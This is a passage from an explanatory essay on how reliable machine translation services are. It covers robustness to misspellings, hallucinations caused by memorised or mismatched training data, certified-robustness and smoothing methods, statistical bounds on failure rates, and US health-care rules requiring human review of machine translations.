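A provider that knows which surface changes cause errors can add them to the training data. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with transcripts of TED talks. They trained models on text with different kinds of spelling error and tested each model on every kind. The table gives BLEU scores for French into English with a model that reads words letter by letter.

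| Errors in training text | No errors in test | Two letters swapped | All letters scrambled | Wrong key pressed | Real human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| All letters scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Wrong key pressed | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mix of these three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

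Training on text with errors helped the models handle those kinds of error but helped little with others. Training on scrambled words also helped with swapped letters, which are a milder form of scrambling, but not with wrong keys. Training on the mixture worked well on everything, though it lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points. The score of 36.0 for real errors may be too high, because the training and test texts drew on the same lists of misspellings.

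Belinkov and Bisk also tested Google Translate. When they replaced about 40% of the words in the French test with real misspellings, its BLEU score fell from 43.3 to 16.7. Running the text through Google's own spelling correction before translating it raised the score only to 21.4. For Czech, the correction made the translation slightly worse.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later reported more encouraging results from combining four kinds of artificial error in the training data. The method recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real misspellings, and changed scores on clean text by less than a point. But it had no significant effect on a test of noisy social media text, where misspellings are only one of the difficulties.

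None of these experiments tested punctuation changes. If the same pattern holds for punctuation, training a model on sentences without full stops would protect it against missing full stops but not against added quotation marks.

Models can become more robust to errors without being deliberately trained on them. The open language models that Peters and Martins tested coped much better with misspellings than older systems, although their developers had used no technique designed for that purpose. More varied training text is a plausible reason, but the models also differ from the older systems in size and design. The source language matters too. In the translation tests of *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, misspellings generally harmed translation into English more than translation from English, especially when the source language had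 little training data and its own script, as Armenian and Georgian do.

### Memorised sentences and mismatched pairs

Some large changes probably have little to do with near-ties. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt studied memorised sentences in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They trained 10 German–English models on different parts of a set of 160,000 sentence pairs. They counted a sentence as memorised if models translated it much better when it had been in their training data than when it had not. One of the most memorised was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

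The researchers then put a common word in front of each sentence and looked for outputs that had almost nothing in common with the original translation. At least one added word had this effect on 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but on only 1 of 100 others. The difference was much smaller, 8 against 4, with a cruder measure of memorisation that counted only exact matches.

A model that has memorised a translation presumably gives it a much higher probability than any alternative. If so, the added word must have changed d by a very large amount, perhaps because the model had learnt the sentence as a whole and the altered version no longer matched it. The study doesn't report the probabilities that would confirm this.

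Raunak and colleagues also added wrongly paired sentences to the training data, about 12% of the total. They then translated 21 German sentences to see what the models had learnt.

| Wrong pairs added | BLEU on an ordinary test | Results for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21 English sentences, each paired with 1,000 unrelated German ones | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data |
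| 21 German sentences, each paired with 1,000 unrelated English ones | 34.03 | 16 outputs that repeated the same phrases |

In the second case, the 21 German test sentences had not appeared in training. One was about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future, but the output was about a football player's victory. In the third case, the test used the same German sentences that had received the wrong translations. From English into German, the same two kinds of faulty data produced only 2 hallucinations and 10 repetitive outputs.

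Web pages with leftover placeholder text would create such pairs. The ordinary test score moved by less than 0.4 points, so a developer who watched only the average would not have noticed the damage.

Larger amounts of bad data do lower average translation quality. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added an equal amount of uncleaned web text to a good training set. A statistical system gained 1.2 BLEU points, while a neural one lost 9.9. A provider that adds unfiltered data to a neural model's training set could therefore make its translations worse.

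Bad pairs also make the pseudo-label method risky, because a model can pass its errors to the next one. Raunak and colleagues estimated that their original training data contained 41 hallucinated translations. The number rose to 120 when a model trained on that data retranslated the German side, and to 688 with a model trained on the 21 repeated English sentences. These counts are approximate, but they suggest that a provider should check machine translations before training on them.

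### What remains an inference for commercial services

The experiments above identified causes only in models that researchers trained themselves or could inspect. Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator do not return the probabilities needed to calculate d, so researchers can only infer that near-ties occur in those services. Some edits that Wallace and colleagues found by attacking copies of commercial systems also worked on the originals. This provides some indirect support for the inference, but shared word associations could produce the same result.

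Retraining is the most likely reason a service's output changes over months. A provider could also change how it cleans the source text, how many candidates it keeps in beam search, what instructions it gives a language model, or which model handles a request. DeepL and Google announce some major releases but don't publish their training data or a full record of smaller changes, so nobody outside the companies can tell which change caused a particular regression.

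Google pointed to its training data to explain the "lorem ipsum" outputs and the religious prophecies, but it has not confirmed the link between full stops and headlines.

Outsiders could still test one prediction of the near-tie account. Sentences whose translations flip when a full stop is added or removed should have small gaps, so more of them should change at the next update than sentences whose translations stay the same. A tester could collect both kinds, matched for length and subject, translate each several times, and repeat the test after a provider announces a new model. If both groups changed equally often, near-ties would be a poor explanation for that service's regressions.

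## What can be guaranteed about a translation service

A buyer might want a translation service to guarantee good average quality, stable output when the source text changes in specified ways, a correct translation of every text, or a procedure that catches errors. Each guarantee needs different evidence.

| Promise | Evidence that would support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good average quality | Scores on a random sample of the kind of text the customer will submit | Single sentences can come out with the opposite meaning |
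| Stability under named changes | A test of those changes on a random sample, or a proof that covers them all | Both versions can be wrong in the same way |
| Correctness on every input | A proof for every possible source | Nothing, but nobody can supply the proof |
| A procedure that catches errors | A trial with known errors, counting how many the procedure finds | Some errors get past the procedure |

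Proving that a service is always correct would require an exact definition of a correct translation, and people who know both languages often disagree about what counts as correct. Some source texts also omit information the translator needs, such as whether an English "you" is formal or familiar, and a better model can't recover it.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester picks 3,000 sentences at random, translates them with a service and finds no failures. If the service fails on a share p of such sentences, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p that remains is:

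p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 3,000 sentences finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At Google's volume of a trillion words a month, and ten words to a sentence, that rate would mean 100 million failures a month. A single failure in the test raises the limit to about 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%.

Checking 3,000 translations at one a minute takes a bilingual person 50 hours. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million sentences and 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. DeepL upgraded its quality-optimised models three times in the year to March 2026, so the model would have changed many times before the checking finished.

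The limit on the failure rate applies only to the version tested and to text like the sample. A clean result on news articles is weak evidence that the service handles tenancy letters well, and no evidence that it can withstand an attacker who searches for a sentence that fails. The limit also depends on the checker noticing every failure. If the checker notices only 80%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

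The same formula applies to tests of stability. Google produced no inconsistent pairs on Jwalapuram's 748 German sentences with an added full stop. If those sentences had been a random sample, this result would have put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of inconsistent pairs. It would not have put a bound on the rate of flips, which the study did not count.

Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the tester repeats the test after every update, the chance that at least one limit is wrong grows and could reach 46% over 12 independent tests. To be 95% confident that all 12 limits of 0.1% are correct, the tester would need about 5,500 sentences per test instead of 3,000.

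### Proofs instead of samples

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change in a defined set alters a model's result. For a model f and a set S(x) of allowed versions of an input x, the proof shows that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), but not that f(x) is correct.

A tester can check every version of a sentence when there are only a few. If the only change is adding or removing a final full stop, there are two versions, and for a fixed model that always gives the same output for the same input, translating both shows whether the full stop changes the translation. But if each word in a 20-word sentence has four possible replacements, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, which is too many to check.

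*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes *interval bound propagation*, which calculates, one layer at a time, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take under any allowed word replacement. This avoids having to try every replacement.

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive when a score d is above zero, and d = 2a − b. If the allowed replacements keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.5, then d lies between 0.3 and 1.1, so the label stays positive whichever replacements an attacker picks.

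The calculated range is often wider than the real one. If a and b are always equal and both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then a − b is always 0, but the method treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess grows with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to be useful for a deep model such as BERT. Training a network to keep its ranges narrow helps, but only the provider of a commercial service can do that.

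Researchers developed these proofs mainly for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, so a proof only has to show that one label's score stays higher than the others. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) verified sentiment and news-topic classifiers against synonym substitutions and character changes. The 2022 study used a different method and certified 90.58% of results on Yelp reviews and 76.45% on IMDB film reviews.

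Those figures are high for a single decision, but a translation involves many. If each of 20 word choices independently had a 90% chance of a certificate, only 12% of sentences would have certificates for all 20. Punctuation is harder still, because a new full stop lengthens the input, whereas a synonym usually replaces an existing word. Interval methods also don't suit models that read characters or fragments of words, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), and translation models normally read fragments.

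### Smoothing, and why free text resists it

Randomized smoothing works without access to the inside of the model. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common label. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give the standard result for two labels. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, no change to the input smaller than R can alter the winner, where:

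R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64, and with p = 0.99 it is 1.16. A small shift in the input moves the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the original model may still change its answer on a single input.

Free text breaks the vote. If every different wording counts as its own label, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10⁸⁹ outputs of 20 tokens, and two good translations that differ by one synonym compete with each other. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model, which they call an oracle, to group answers with the same meaning before counting. If the oracle makes mistakes at a rate ε below one half, and the largest group's share of the votes is at least q, then for two possible meanings the true share is at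 least:

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.94. In translation, however, the oracle's error rate, ε, could vary widely between sentences. An oracle could be right about 98% of ordinary pairs and still put "The tenant paid" and "The tenant did not pay" in the same group nearly every time, because they share most of their words. Its error rate for that sentence would be far above one half, and the proof would no longer hold.

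Cost is another obstacle. The original method needs at least 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each input, which for a 50-character sentence would cost $10 to $100 to translate at Google's 2020 price. Seferis and colleagues calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough, with little loss, which could reduce the $10 figure to 10 cents. But their guarantees cover only changes to images, and they leave changes to characters and words for future work.

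*Center Smoothing* (2021) does not need labels. It samples many outputs, picks one that is close to most of the others, and limits how far that output can move when the input changes slightly. Its experiments include models that reconstruct images, where distance is easy to define. Translation would need a distance based on meaning, which chrF does not measure.

Making a model more stable can also make it less accurate. The 2022 study reports that SAFER, a smoothing method for text classifiers, gains some robustness only when accuracy on unaltered text falls from 96% to 82%. SAFER randomly replaces words, sometimes with unrelated ones, which blurs the distinctions the classifier needs. *CluCERT* (2025), which applies smoothing to language models, tries to reduce both the computation and the damage to meaning, but it still describes the use of smoothing on text as limited. No certificate for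 a commercial translation service appears to be public.

### Measures that work without a proof

Normalising the source text can guarantee identical translations despite a few kinds of change. If a program adds any missing final full stop before translation, sentences with and without it reach the model as the same text, so a fixed model with no randomness must give the same output. The same holds for straight and curly quotation marks, but not for a comma that may carry meaning. However, Jwalapuram concluded that normalising punctuation is unlikely to improve the translations.

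Comparing the outputs for several variants covers more kinds of change. It would have exposed Google's trouble with the electrician sentence in March 2019. Like a metamorphic test, it misses errors that all the variants share, so it would probably have missed Google's lasting error on "Pierre's parents miss him".

The program also needs a rule for which differences matter. Fadaee and Monz expected a one-word change in the source to cause at most two edits to the translation, in a single place, but a translation that lost a "not" could also meet that standard. For a surface change, it is safer to flag every difference except the corresponding punctuation mark and have a bilingual person review it. The reviewer would have to read many paraphrases, particularly in translations from Japanese.

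Quality estimation scores a machine translation using the source text but no human translation. A company can use the scores to decide which translations a person should check. Because serious errors are rare, most of the flagged translations may be fine. Suppose 100 of 100,000 translations are seriously wrong, and quality estimation flags 90 of those along with 2% of the good ones. A reviewer would then read 2,088 translations instead of 100,000, but 1,998 of them would be good, and 10 seriously wrong translations would go out unchecked.

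Such a score is not the probability that a translation is correct unless someone has checked it against human judgements. The company could have a translator read 3,000 translations drawn at random from those the program passed. If none were wrong, the failure rate among passed translations would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This result would apply only until the translation model, the scoring program or the kind of text changed.

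Old test results would stay valid for longer if the provider froze the model and every other setting that affects the output. Google Cloud and DeepL let customers choose a type of model, but this helps much less, because DeepL has upgraded its models without changing the type it reports. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same files for as long as it likes, but the model's existing errors will remain, and a change of hardware may still alter the rounding.

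Customers who can't keep using one version of the service can retest it regularly. Running a private list of a few hundred sentences with checked translations every week would reveal many unannounced updates. Translating each sentence several times helps distinguish an update from random variation in the output. The list only shows whether those sentences broke, so estimating the overall failure rate still requires a fresh random sample. Methods that increase model inertia would reduce the changes between versions, but only the provider can apply them.

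### A legal duty to have a person check

Promises to catch translation errors usually rely on human review, which US law requires for some machine translations in health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, says its regulations cover nearly all health-care organisations.

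The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the current regulations in May 2024. The provision on machine translation is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. If a covered organisation uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when any one of these conditions holds:

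- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A consent form would probably meet all three. According to National Law Review's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, many health-care documents are likely to meet at least one. The duty falls on the hospital or insurer, not on Google or DeepL, and it doesn't apply when a patient pastes a letter into a translation app at home.

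HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to the organisations concerned, explains that a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages and be able to translate accurately, without omissions or additions. An employee's own claim to speak the language is not enough.

Under an earlier version of the HHS rule, Slator reported, automated translation met the duty only if a qualified translator had reviewed and edited it. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when HHS proposed the present wording in 2022, it argued that inaccurate translations could still have serious consequences, and that all the studies it had reviewed found error rates too high for use. Those studies predate the large language models that Google and DeepL now use, so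 they are poor evidence of current error rates. But even an error rate of one in a thousand would matter in a hospital, so the case for review doesn't depend on those studies alone.

A commenter asked HHS to require a human check of all machine translation. HHS declined, and also chose not to make organisations tell patients when they use machine translation, the National Law Review reports. But the letter of December 2024 says organisations should warn patients that the translation may contain errors where the rule doesn't require review. The letter is guidance and doesn't bind the public.

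The letter also allows for emergencies. If an ambulance crew has no other language help, it may be reasonable for them to use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. This check comes too late to prevent a wrong treatment, though it may allow staff to correct one. Waiting can also be dangerous. *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a survey in which 30% of adults with limited English who had used health care in the past three years had difficulty understanding a provider's instructions.

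One sentence of the letter loosely describes the cases that need no review as those where the text is not critical, accuracy is not essential, "or" the language is not complex. The regulation requires review if the text is critical, accuracy is essential, or the language is complex, so an organisation can skip review only when none of these applies. An instruction such as "Do not eat before your operation" still needs a translator's check, even though it is plainly worded.

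The rule in section 92.201 is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which concern gender identity, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. HHS said on 1 June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin.

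In July 2026, HHS removed liability for "disparate impact" from its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate impact means that a rule or practice harms one group more than others without any intent to discriminate. LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. It may make some complaints about language access harder to bring under that law, but it does not repeal the duty to review machine translations, which was still in the text of 92.201 in force on 20 July 2026.

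State laws mostly rely on disclosure. The National Law Review reports that Texas requires providers to disclose AI use in health-care services, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications not reviewed by a human. A California bill, AB 1242, still pending when the article was published, would exclude AI output without human review from the legal definition of a translation.

The federal rule requires review but sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require hospitals to test reviewers, so complying with it doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. A hospital could test a translator by adding 100 known errors, such as missing negations and wrong doses, to draft translations and counting how many the translator finds. If the translator found 95, the hospital could be 95% confident that the translator misses less than about 10% of errors of that kind. A US Commission on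 Civil Rights report, as summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, lists overreliance on machine translation or AI without clear quality controls among the problems in health care.

### Reading for the gist

Most people use translation services for texts with lower stakes than a consent form, and many would consider today's services reliable enough for a restaurant review or a foreign news story. US government advice partly supports this view. *Introduction to translation technology*, a page for federal web teams, suggests using the European Commission's eTranslation to get the gist of a text or as a starting point for a human-quality translation. HHS also accepts that some documents carry more risk than others.

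These are recommendations, not measurements, though the small effect of full stops on average quality in Jwalapuram's study offers some support. A more direct test would be to ask readers questions about a machine-translated article and compare their answers with those of people who had read a human translation.

The length of the text matters as well as its subject. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand is translated with its meaning reversed, and that the errors are independent. A news story of 20 sentences would then have a 2% chance of containing at least one such error, and a reader might well notice it from the rest of the story. A contract of 500 sentences would have a 39% chance, and nothing else in the contract might show that a clause had been reversed.

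Readers can't always tell how important a text is before they translate it. A letter from a landlord may be a greeting or a notice to leave, and a tenant who uses a translation to find out is already relying on the translation.
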